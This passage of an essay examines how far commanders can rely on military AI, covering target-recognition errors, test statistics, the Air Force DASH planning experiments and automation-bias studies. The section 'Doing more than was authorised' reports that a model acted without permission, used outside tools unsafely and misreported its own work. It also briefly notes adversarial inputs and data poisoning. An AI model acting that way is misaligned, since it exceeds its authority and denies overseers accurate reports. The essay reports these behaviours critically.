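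In this experiment, the ground alone was enough for a fairly high score. That doesn't show how much the ordinary network, which had the whole image, depended on the ground. The 40 civilian vehicles provide better evidence on that point. When Shaya removed everything but the vehicle from those images, accuracy in the unfamiliar scenes rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been causing some of the network's errors.

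Researchers warned about the ground in MSTAR images as early as 2004, but Shaya found that the problem persisted in SARATR-X, a newer model first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the other network's 99.1 per cent on ordinary MSTAR images, so an officer comparing the two products by that score would have seen no difference. With the vehicle removed from the images, SARATR-X still scored 79.2 per cent, about six points more than the other network, which suggests that it had learned more about terrain from its extra training. On the unfamiliar scenes, it scored only 16.8 per cent.

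### When an enemy wants the software to fail

In war, an opponent looks for conditions in which the software does badly, and camouflage is a long-standing way to create them. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. When tested on seven of those types, the detector scored 86.6 out of 100 for locating and identifying uncamouflaged vehicles. Its score fell to 56.8 when the vehicles were under branches, netting or multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor.

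Most of the vehicles were still easy to see because the photographs were largely close-ups taken from the ground. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart when leaves or netting hid their distinguishing parts. The study is therefore a poor guide to how well a drone would identify vehicles from the air, where finding them is also difficult.

Stein and colleagues also recovered 13 of the 30 lost points. They used a commercial-style AI image editor to add camouflage to their training photographs, so they needed no photographs of camouflaged vehicles for training. When these edited images made up a quarter of the training mix, the detector scored 69.9 on camouflaged vehicles and did no worse on the others. Drawing black bars across the photographs instead raised the score to 62.6, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

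The method worked best on branches and netting, which the editor could already draw convincingly. The editor could not draw multi-spectral covers well, and its first attempts slightly lowered the detector's average score on them. The score rose above the starting point only after the researchers tuned the editor on 14 real photographs of such covers. Defenders can therefore prepare for camouflage they have seen or can describe, but the enemy decides what to use next. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker quoted in Air Force Times, considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

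Enemies can also attack the software more directly. They can make small changes to an input that are designed to produce a wrong answer. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a 2025 survey of radar target recognition, lists resistance to such changes and to jamming among a system's requirements. Enemies can also tamper with the training data, which Stadelmann and colleagues mention as a way to alter a model's behaviour before anyone uses it. Simpson took the 2021 test as a reminder that false data could fool a targeting program. If the ground affects a model's answer as much as Shaya found, an opponent might gain something just by parking a vehicle somewhere unusual, without disguising it.

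Decoys and disguises also fool people, but a deception aimed at people has to look convincing to them, so a suspicious officer has some idea of what to look for. A deception aimed at a model may not resemble anything the officer would recognize.

### High confidence in wrong answers

Recognition software usually attaches a score to each answer, and operators naturally read a high score as a reason to rely on the answer. Simpson's biggest worry about the Air Force test was the program's confidence. It was right about a quarter of the time, but it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Simpson blamed the people who had given the program the wrong training data.

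The same training produces both a model's answer and its confidence score, so a model that has learned the wrong thing can easily give its errors high scores. Stadelmann and colleagues accept that engineers can measure a model's uncertainty, for example by comparing the answers of several models. But these methods require extra computing power and expertise, many commercial systems don't include them, and a model that uses them can still give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

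Shaya found a related problem when a system's training images were incomplete. He trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types only at 15. At 60 degrees, it identified those ten types correctly 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when none of the 40 types had training images at that angle. It mistook 89.5 per cent of the 60-degree images of the ten types for one of the other 30. Shaya thinks the network had come to treat a 60-degree view as a sign that the vehicle was one of those 30 types.

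An intelligence officer could therefore see a new enemy vehicle, known from only a few pictures, labelled as an old one. Testing the system on familiar vehicles would not reveal the problem, because the 30 well-covered types scored 68.6 per cent at the same angle. Shaya describes such results as confident misidentifications, though his experiment counted the names the network gave, not its confidence in them.

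A system can report uncertainty more honestly by giving several possible answers. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), a speaker named Roth described prediction sets, lists of labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent. A blurred picture of a small rodent might produce the set "squirrel, weasel, muskrat", which leaves the animal uncertain but rules out a truck. An officer deciding whether to fire would probably learn more from "launcher or recovery truck" than from "launcher, 90 per cent". However, the chosen rate is assured only when new images resemble those that engineers used to set up the method, so distribution shift can undermine this remedy too.

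### Invented facts and unworkable plans

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write text by predicting what is likely to come next, which may not be true. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a model's answer to an altered version of a well-known riddle, in which a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because the boy is his son. The altered version stated that the surgeon was the boy's father. Asked who the surgeon was to the boy, the model still answered that the surgeon was his mother. That is the right answer to the usual riddle, and the model's training data presumably included many versions of it.

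An error like this is easy to spot in a two-sentence riddle but harder to spot in a long intelligence summary, where the invented parts are as fluent as the rest and the reader may have no other source at hand. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes a chatbot that invented a nuclear cargo in 2026, and adds that newer leading models make things up less often than older ones but still do it.

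Planning software can fail by producing something that looks like a plan but would not work. In DASH-2, a 2025 Air Force exercise, staff and AI tools had to work out how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reported that people using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes. The AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but some of those plans would not have worked.

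The speed at which an AI tool writes plans is a poor guide to how much time a headquarters would save, because someone still has to find the bad ones. The human planners spent a little over five minutes on each plan. If checking a plan took half as long as writing one, checking the tool's ten would take about 27 minutes, longer than the planners needed to write their three. The tools could still be worth using, because ten options may include a better one, or because a second program could reject plans that break simple rules about fuel or range.

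Plans are also harder to check than images. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College publication, argues that the ordinary standard of trust suits software that identifies enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle verify an identification and engineers can retrain the model if it was wrong. That standard is harder to apply to language models that analyse intelligence and plan operations.

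### The same mistake in every copy

If three officers independently examine the same vehicle, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for a launcher, the chance that all three make the mistake is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If three drones with the same error rate run identical software and receive much the same image, they will probably all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that all three are wrong is close to one in 20. Agreement among the drones adds almost nothing to the first drone's report.

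A commander needs to know whether a system's errors come singly or together, and average accuracy does not show this. Stadelmann and colleagues describe software that inspects manufactured goods and judges 95 per cent of images correctly. A large item may need 30 images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. If the software instead got all 30 images of an item right or all 30 wrong, only 5 per cent of items would have an error, but every image of those items would be misjudged. In a force of 30 drones with the same 95 per cent accuracy, the first pattern would mean frequent isolated mistakes, and the second would mean that the whole force occasionally fails on the same day.

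Using different models helps less than one might hope if they learn from the same data. Shaya trained each network three times from different random starting points, and it relied on background every time. This was true of both his main networks, although one had first learned from photographs and the other from radar images. An army that buys from two suppliers for safety could end up with the same weakness in both products. Stadelmann and colleagues raise a similar concern about opposing sides that rely on similar software, which they compare to the same advisor working for everyone.

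People share errors too. Officers learn from the same manuals and hear the same briefings, and the bombers over Hanoi all flew the same routes because one headquarters had planned them. But the crews noticed the danger and complained, which identical copies of a program would not do. Engineers can send a correction to every copy at once, which is an advantage, but they have to be sure of it because a bad update also reaches every copy.

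### Doing more than was authorised

All the failures so far involve a system that does its task badly, but a system can also exceed its authority while doing its task well. An image classifier can hardly do this, since it only names what is in the picture. The problem arises with software that works through a long task by itself and can use other programs.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. At times it also failed to report accurately what it had or had not done.

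This resembles a failure of integrity more than one of skill. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. Practice helps a lieutenant who misses a target, but it would make one who leaves the assigned area and then files a false report more dangerous, and the false report also keeps the commander from finding out. The model's users face the same problem even if it has no character or intention to deceive. The U.S. Air Force's warning that dishonesty quickly erodes trust seems to apply to the model better than anything the service has written about competence.

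OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Mission command requires much the same balance from subordinates, who should act without waiting for orders but stay within the commander's intent. GPT-6.1 Astra was a general-purpose product, not a weapon, so its test results are no evidence that any weapon in use behaves this way. They do suggest that a system won't learn the limits of its authority just by becoming more capable.

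### Guessing where the errors will fall

Stadelmann and colleagues accept that a good model may make fewer mistakes on average than people do. They argue that its remaining errors occur in different situations, because a model works from statistical patterns and not from an understanding of causes. People do badly when they are tired, stressed or overloaded with information, and the way someone presents a problem can sway them. A commander knows these weaknesses from experience, so she can expect a pilot who has been awake for 20 hours to miss things, and most pilots to confuse two vehicles that look alike. Software doesn't tire, but it may fail to recognize a common vehicle in a clear picture because the vehicle is standing on unfamiliar ground.

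Stadelmann and colleagues think operators who understand how machine learning works can foresee some of its errors. In one of their hypothetical examples, a model recommends a site as a target because it resembles places that were hostile in earlier conflicts, but civilians have begun using such sites for their own supplies since the training data was collected. An officer who knows the data is old has a reason to look again. In another example, software that flags sudden changes in enemy movements misses a gradual change that might worry an experienced analyst. These examples are plausible, but they are not evidence that a course in machine learning makes officers better at predicting errors.

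Shaya's work on angles gives firmer support to the view that people can anticipate some failures. Average accuracy fell at each step as the test angle moved further from the nearest training angle, and a radar operator normally knows the angle. Shaya therefore proposes comparing the angle of each new image with those of the reference images for each possible vehicle, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This simple rule uses information the system already has and doesn't require a better model.

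Another approach is to keep the task narrow enough for people to notice a strange result. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, a general in charge of the service's battle-network programs, says that when uses are restricted, people can still have a fairly good intuition about what the results should look like. People can catch an absurd answer, such as a tank in the middle of a lake, more easily than the wrong model of tank where tanks are common.

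Both approaches depend on someone having identified which factors matter. The radar records angle as a single number, but no comparable number measures how much a factory yard differs from bare soil, and researchers had to run experiments to show that software could identify a tank from a strip of ground. A commander who knows about these mechanisms can judge which missions are riskier, but can seldom predict which vehicle the software will get wrong.

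The two wingmen who attacked the recovery truck made a foreseeable error, because a raised crane obviously resembles a launch rail. If the jet had attacked because of the gravel under the truck's wheels, the error would have surprised everyone, including the engineers. The jet's 199 correct decisions would not have ruled out such an error if they had all involved the same kind of ground.

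## What a record of good performance can prove

The sceptic's third premise is that a machine's record, even one of two hundred decisions, becomes weak evidence once conditions change. How much a record proves depends on how many decisions it contains and how closely they resemble the next one. Statisticians can calculate how strong the evidence from a given number of decisions is, but the resemblance is harder to judge.

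### How many successes in a row

Suppose a system has a fixed chance R, its reliability, of getting any one trial right, and no trial affects another. The chance of n successes in a row is then Rⁿ. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time will get through ten trials without a failure about 60 per cent of the time, so ten clean trials are weak evidence that a system is better than that. It will get through 45 only about 10 per cent of the time. Testers who see 45 straight successes therefore conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the system is at least 95 per cent reliable, because a worse system would have passed less than one time in ten.

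For any reliability R and confidence C, testers need the smallest n for which Rⁿ is no more than 1 − C. Taking natural logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up to a whole number. In the example, ln(0.10) is −2.303 and ln(0.95) is −0.0513, and dividing one by the other gives 44.9, hence 45 trials.

| Reliability to show | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 45 |
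| 99% | 90% | 230 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

To rule out a given failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers need roughly three divided by that rate in failure-free trials. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, that is nearly 30,000 trials.

Testers who allow one failure need more trials to show the same reliability. They have to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none, so Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ must be no more than 1 − C. For 99 per cent reliability (R) at 90 per cent confidence (C), the number of trials (n) rises from 230 to 388. Testers also have to decide before they start how many failures to allow. If they keep testing until the results look good enough, they will pass more bad systems than the stated confidence implies.

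The two wingmen each made one mistake in 200 decisions. At 90 per cent confidence, that record shows that each is at least 98 per cent reliable, so its true error rate could be nearly 2 per cent, almost four times the observed rate. Neither record is enough to show 99 per cent reliability, and even 200 correct decisions out of 200 would have fallen slightly short.

Confidence in this sense describes the test, and an officer can easily misread it as the chance that the system is good. Imagine that an army tests 100 products, of which ten are nearly perfect and 90 are only 94 per cent reliable. All ten good ones will probably get through 45 trials without a failure, but so will five or six of the others. More than a third of the products that pass would be worse than the test was meant to guarantee, so the army still has to consider what it knew about its suppliers beforehand when it judges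 a product that passed.

### Trials that overlap, and trials that someone staged

Avengers marks about 12,000 targets a week by the Ukrainian ministry's count, so it could complete 2,995 trials in under two days. But it is hard to find out which marks were right, since the vehicle may be behind enemy lines or already burnt out. Many of the marks also won't be independent trials, because the same tank may appear in hundreds of video frames, and vehicles in a column on one road share the same light, dust and background.

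Suppose testers collect ten images on each of 23 flights, and the software gets all 230 right. If its answers within a flight tend to be right or wrong together, the test is closer to 23 independent trials than to 230. Without any errors, 230 independent trials would support a claim of about 99 per cent reliability, but 23 support a claim of only about 90 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the missions to come. Testers work on ranges, in simulators and with recorded data, at times and places they have chosen and without enemy fire. Suppose 90 per cent of a jet's missions are like its tests, and it is 99.9 per cent reliable on those. If it is right only half the time on the remaining tenth, its overall reliability is 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 95 per cent. The testers' figure would be correct for the conditions they tested, but the commander would see about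 50 errors in every thousand missions instead of one.

An enemy who looks for the software's weak spots can shift these proportions on purpose. A factory fault that occurs once in a thousand items will probably stay about that rare until the process changes, but an opponent in war who discovers such a fault will try to cause it every time. When a system succeeds, the enemy therefore has a reason to end the conditions in which it succeeded.

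### When an update changes the system

A record also covers only the version of the software that was tested. DASH-2 was a 2025 exercise in which planning tools competed with Air Force staff. One adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). It would be foolish to refuse such an improvement to preserve an old record. But another adjustment might lower the share just as much, and results from before a change don't show whether it made the software better or worse.

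How much of the old record still applies after an update depends on what the engineers changed. New colours on the operator's display should not affect target recognition, although they might affect how the operator reads the display. Retraining a learned model can change its output for any image. Engineers can at least run the new version on all the old test cases, which may take only hours, to check whether it performs worse on any of them. Better results on those cases are weaker evidence of improvement if the engineers used the same cases to design the update.

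Frequent updates can keep a record permanently short. If a unit checks 20 decisions a week and the supplier retrains the model every two weeks, each version has at most 40 checked decisions, however many years the product has been in service. That is enough to show about 94 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence.

### A captain's record is short too

By the same arithmetic, a captain who has commanded her company well in 20 exercises has shown a reliability of only 89 per cent. Few colonels would judge her that way, because they also know where she trained and how other officers with that training have performed, and each exercise shows them more than whether she passed. If she explains that she avoided a bridge because the enemy had probably aimed artillery at it, a colonel can expect her to be wary of the nearest ford for the same reason, even though the exercise didn't test that.

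It may be unfair to assume that a human subordinate's understanding will carry over to new situations but deny a machine the same credit. Commanders mostly make this assumption about people, and sometimes learn too late that it was wrong. An excellent company commander can make a poor battalion commander. Explanations help, but people can explain a sound principle and then forget it under fire. Machines also have some advantages in testing. A thousand drones running the same software contribute to one record, while each captain has to build her own, and testers can put a machine in dangerous situations that they would never risk with a person.

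A commander knows from experience what tends to confuse people, but has no such guide to a learned model. The model will often have a longer record than a person, but the commander will know less about when that record stops predicting performance.

The third premise is therefore right about new conditions, though it overstates the contrast with humans if it implies that a human record doesn't have the same problem. The premise doesn't apply to familiar conditions. Nearly 3,000 independent, correctly scored trials of an unchanged system are better evidence about the next similar case than most commanders will ever have about a subordinate.

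### Plans that nobody can mark right or wrong

These calculations require someone to decide whether each trial succeeded. In *From Reliability to Fit*, C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs a research department at the Army War College, therefore looks for a different standard for plans. He points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may have rested on reasoning that happened to work once. Using terms from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, he separates puzzles, which have a right answer, from mysteries, which have none, much as Benk and Sokol separate small-world from large-world problems. The location of an enemy brigade is a puzzle, while what its commander will do if the government falls is closer to a mystery.

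Outcomes alone may reveal little about how good a program is. Suppose a good planning program's plans succeed 70 per cent of the time and a bad one's 40 per cent, because luck and the enemy also affect the result. A headquarters tries ten plans from one program and keeps it if at least six succeed. It would keep the bad program about one time in six and reject the good one nearly as often. In practice the ten operations would also differ in difficulty, and a program given the hardest ones would look worse than it was.

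Pfaff separates the two kinds of task a little too sharply, however, because some judgements of enemy intent can be checked later. If a program gives a 70 per cent chance that a brigade will cross a river by Friday, an officer can see on Saturday whether it crossed. After a few hundred such forecasts, the officer can see whether events given a 70 per cent chance happened about that often. But acting on a forecast can spoil the test. If a general destroys the bridge on Wednesday, nobody will learn whether the brigade would have crossed.

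Instead of reliability, Pfaff proposes judging how well the whole human-machine system fits its environment. He divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is whether the system picks up the relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly, without overloading its users. Inferential fit is whether people and software together produce plausible explanations that suit the situation and can guide action. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback then corrects the understanding behind them. Commanders and staffs would judge all three in every decision cycle and watch for signs that their understanding was starting to diverge from events.

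Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay less attention to it. A better score for the software alone may therefore do little or nothing to improve what the headquarters does, which is a good reason to assess the whole system. Soldiers judge combat units in roughly this way, by whether infantry, artillery and supply work together where they have to fight.

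Pfaff offers no scale for fit and no threshold below which a system would fail, but some of it looks measurable. Exercise directors know where every simulated unit is, so they can count how many appear correctly on the staff's map and time how long officers take to read it. They could also plant a false report and time how long the staff and its software take to discard it, which would be a reasonable test of adaptive fit. Inferential fit is the hardest to measure. Experts could rate explanations for plausibility, but a language model's false explanations can be as plausible as its true ones.

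Measuring fit would also bring back the problem of short records. A staff that has been through 12 decision cycles has supplied only 12 observations, probably overlapping ones from a single campaign, and a new operations officer may change the system as much as a software update would. Pfaff compares a fitting system to a predator, which only needs to catch enough of what it chases to survive. But a predator that misses can usually hunt again the next day, while a battalion lost to a bad plan is not available for the next cycle. His three parts would be useful as questions for the people who run exercises, but they do not yet give a commander a standard that a system could clearly fail.

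### Software against staff officers in Las Vegas

Defenders of these systems answer sceptics that someone has to make the plan or identify the target, so a machine need only err less often than the people who would otherwise do it. The US Air Force has been gathering evidence on planning in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each sprint gives software teams about two weeks to build tools for part of air battle managers' work. Breaking Defense reported that after the first sprint, in 2025, the Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made.

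In DASH-2, teams from six companies and one from the Air Force built tools for choosing the best available weapon to destroy a given target. Developers watched crews do the job unaided, then designed software to help them. The final demonstrations compared the speed, quantity and quality of crews' answers with and without the software. The Department of War described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 for each problem. If a tool like the one whose options were 70 per cent valid produced 300 options, about 90 would be invalid.

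In September 2025, DASH-3 tested operators from the United States, Canada and Britain on whole courses of action, including supporting aircraft, refuelling, timing and routes. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. People typically took around 19 minutes, and the software was up to 90 per cent faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, said his team had seen no invented facts.

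Ohlund gave several reasons for caution about the software's apparently decisive win in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the operators unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, to solve within an hour and under stress. Most of the operators knew air operations, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Secrecy rules prevented them from using their usual networks and data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot or misremembered much of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

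The comparison also set the best tool against typical human performance. Suppose seven tools were all exactly 90 per cent reliable, and each made 30 independent plans. The chance that at least one would get 29 or 30 right, about 97 per cent or better, is roughly 76 per cent. Neither account gives the number of plans behind the percentages, so outsiders cannot work out how much luck contributed to the winner's score. However, luck is very unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points. The best software almost certainly produced a higher percentage of workable plans than the people did on these problems, with this preparation.

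Experienced operators working outside their usual field produced plans that failed more than half the time, which counts against the view that human understanding carries over easily to new situations. They had only an hour, and real staffs would have had specialists to ask, so it would be unfair to conclude that training is useless outside its own field. But the experiment gives some support to the view that the usual comparison with AI overrates people.

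A tool can score well in a test that doesn't properly examine a known weakness. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that DASH-2's plans contained subtle errors; for example, a tool might fail to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. DASH-3 could not fully simulate weather. Henley said staff introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 per cent score is therefore poor evidence that the newer tools would choose the right sensor in fog.

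Producing a course of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force lists for making an executable plan. If software did every step, each with an independent 97 per cent chance of success, about 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors. Later steps might correct earlier mistakes, which would improve the result, or build on them without anyone noticing.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three of the functions in an experiment called MASH. One captain told Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task and could do five or six in that time with the tools. This is one operator's estimate of speed. The developers also changed the tools in response to comments during the two-week experiment, and the plans improved in the second week, so a single score for the whole event would mix different versions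 of the software. In July, Ohlund still described the data analysis as "ongoing" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), and he mentioned early trends only in speed and the number of options.

*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), the official account of the latest sprint, also doesn't compare human and machine accuracy. In it, Ohlund said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". This should make them more like war, but it will also make them harder to score, for the reasons Pfaff gives. "Viable and tactically valid" covers things an expert can check on paper, such as fuel and range, but a plan can pass all of those checks and still attack the wrong ridge.

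### Fewer mistakes, and worse ones

For weapons, the best-known version of the argument comes from Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary and vice-chair of the National Security Commission on AI. *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reported his view that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people in battle, and so cause fewer casualties through misidentification. He called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". Two years earlier, he had accused campaigners against such weapons of accepting more civilian deaths because of a weapon that might never exist (Breaking Defense, 2019).

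His case has serious support in the human record. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, reported that misidentification was behind about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and in another a sniper shot at a farmer in a ditch. CNA adds that 17 per cent of US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003 came from fratricide, meaning fire from their own side. NSCAI's final report likewise calls misidentification the leading cause of unintended engagements.

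These figures show that people make terrible mistakes, but not how often. Misidentification accounted for half of the casualties, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many times soldiers identified someone correctly, including when they held fire. Better identification could have prevented at most that half of the casualties.

CNA's examples also involve a harder task than telling one vehicle from another. The sniper presumably saw correctly that there was a man in the ditch, but he misjudged what the man was doing there. Software that recognises tanks better than any gunner may not help with that judgement. Robert Work presented his claim as a hypothesis, and NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* expresses confidence in the lawful use only of autonomous weapons that are "properly designed and tested" and that a person has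 authorised.

Testing whether a machine makes fewer errors than people would take many trials. Suppose people misidentify 2 per cent of targets and a machine 1 per cent. Testers would need about 2,300 decisions from each, made in comparable conditions, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Simulators can supply that many. Combat might too, but commanders would probably give people and machines different missions, which could account for the difference in their error rates.

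Even a machine proven to make fewer mistakes than people might not save lives. If people make 20 mistakes in 1,000 strikes and each mistake kills two civilians, 40 civilians die. A machine might make only five mistakes in the same number of strikes. But if four of them kill two civilians each and the fifth, in which it takes a crowded shelter for a headquarters, kills 100, the total is 108. Testers could easily miss this danger, because an error with a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in each trial has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials.

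People also make rare and dreadful mistakes, so the roles in the example could be reversed. Commanders cannot tell which is safer from the error rate alone. They also need to know how bad the worst errors are, and whether several systems might make them at once, as identical copies of a program can. In the same 2019 article, Robert Work warned that the real danger was AI that processes intelligence and tells people when to fire, especially with nuclear missiles, where no number of small improvements would make up for one large mistake.

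Some critics would reject the comparison even if machines did better on every measure. An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, argues that the moral imperative may be to exclude autonomous weapons that target people directly, partly because software has no moral or legal agency. No record of performance could answer that objection, because the objection doesn't depend on how often the weapon is wrong.

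An officer who accepts the comparison still has to choose between the machine and the captain for each mission, and the choice can vary. The machine may be better at finding launchers in open desert and the captain better at telling farmers from fighters, whichever has the higher overall average. The officer can also limit the harm from an error without proving that the error is impossible. Nobody is likely to run 30,000 realistic trials to rule out a one-in-10,000 mistake, but a jet that carries small warheads and stays away from towns will do less harm if it makes one.

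## Matching reliance to reliability

An officer who chooses between the jet and the captain mission by mission relies on each only as far as the evidence for that task supports. This is calibration, which means matching how far people rely on a system to how reliable it is for a given task and conditions. People who rely on a system too much act on its mistakes or stop looking for things it has missed. Relying on it too little leads them to ignore good information and do by hand, often worse, what the system could have done.

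The crew of the Royal Majesty relied too much on a broken navigation system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite failure aboard the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, preferred their own wrong judgement. Advice to trust machines more would have helped only the Vincennes crew.

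### One detector in two valleys

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. An officer uses it to examine 10,000 objects in a quiet valley, where one in 100 is hostile, and then another 10,000 on a front line, where half are.

| | Quiet valley | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects | 100 | 5,000 |
| Hostile objects flagged | 95 | 4,750 |
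| Harmless objects flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 16% | 95% |
| Hostile objects among those not flagged | 5 of 9,410 | 250 of 5,000 |

If p is the proportion of objects that are hostile, d the proportion of hostile objects that the detector catches and f the proportion of harmless ones that it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

For the quiet valley this gives 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16 per cent. The same software classifies 95 per cent of objects correctly in both places, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as "95 per cent accurate". But an officer in the quiet valley who treats every alarm as 95 per cent certain will be misled, because about five in six alarms there are false.

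Objects that the detector doesn't flag show the reverse pattern, since they are almost certainly harmless in the quiet valley, while one in 20 is hostile on the front line. An officer should therefore be more suspicious of alarms in the valley and of silence on the front line. Psychologists call it a commission error when someone follows a wrong alarm or recommendation, and an omission error when someone fails to act because no alarm came. Both can result from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows, or would show if checked, that the output is wrong.

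How far an officer should rely on an alarm also depends on what the officer plans to do about it. A 16 per cent chance of an incoming missile is ample reason to take cover but a very poor reason to fire at an aircraft that may be an airliner. Before firing, the officer could consult a second detector. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 true alarms and 25 of the 495 false ones, so 78 per cent of the objects flagged by both detectors would be hostile.

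The manufacturer can't supply the proportion of hostile objects, which has to come from intelligence and may change overnight if refugees start using the road. Shaya's experiments showed that the detector's error rates also vary with terrain and viewing angle. A single figure for how much to trust the detector would therefore be wrong nearly everywhere.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

An officer in the quiet valley can work out how much weight an alarm deserves. Researchers have tested how much weight people actually give AI advice, mostly with civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by a few features, practised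 on five pictures with immediate feedback, and then classified ten more. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave its own answer, and the person could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether its advice was right.

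Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how people's background in AI affected their use of its advice. They combined quiz answers, familiarity and practical experience into an index. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest scores. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They suggest that complete beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too heavily, and the best informed know when to check its advice.

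However, changing an answer was not in itself a mistake, because the advice was right about half the time. The lower rate at the top of the curve could mean that well-informed people rejected more bad advice, or that they rejected more advice of any kind. A result in the appendix supports the first explanation for people who had done badly during practice. When those with little AI background switched between right and wrong answers on the algorithm's advice, about 50 per cent of the changes were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

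A bigger difficulty in applying the study to officers is that most participants could barely do the task. In practice, with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a program that has supposedly passed extensive tests. People who got all five practice pictures right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Trained aircraft spotters would presumably be more like the first group.

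### The same test at West Point

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original civilian participants, all 25 or younger and with some university education. In the easier rounds, people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that cadets would follow wrong advice in those rounds 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

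Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the adviser had passed extensive testing as when they were told testing was still under way. They cared little whether it was a person or a program. The civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Given what they had been told, the cadets behaved as well-calibrated users should, although the description was false and the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

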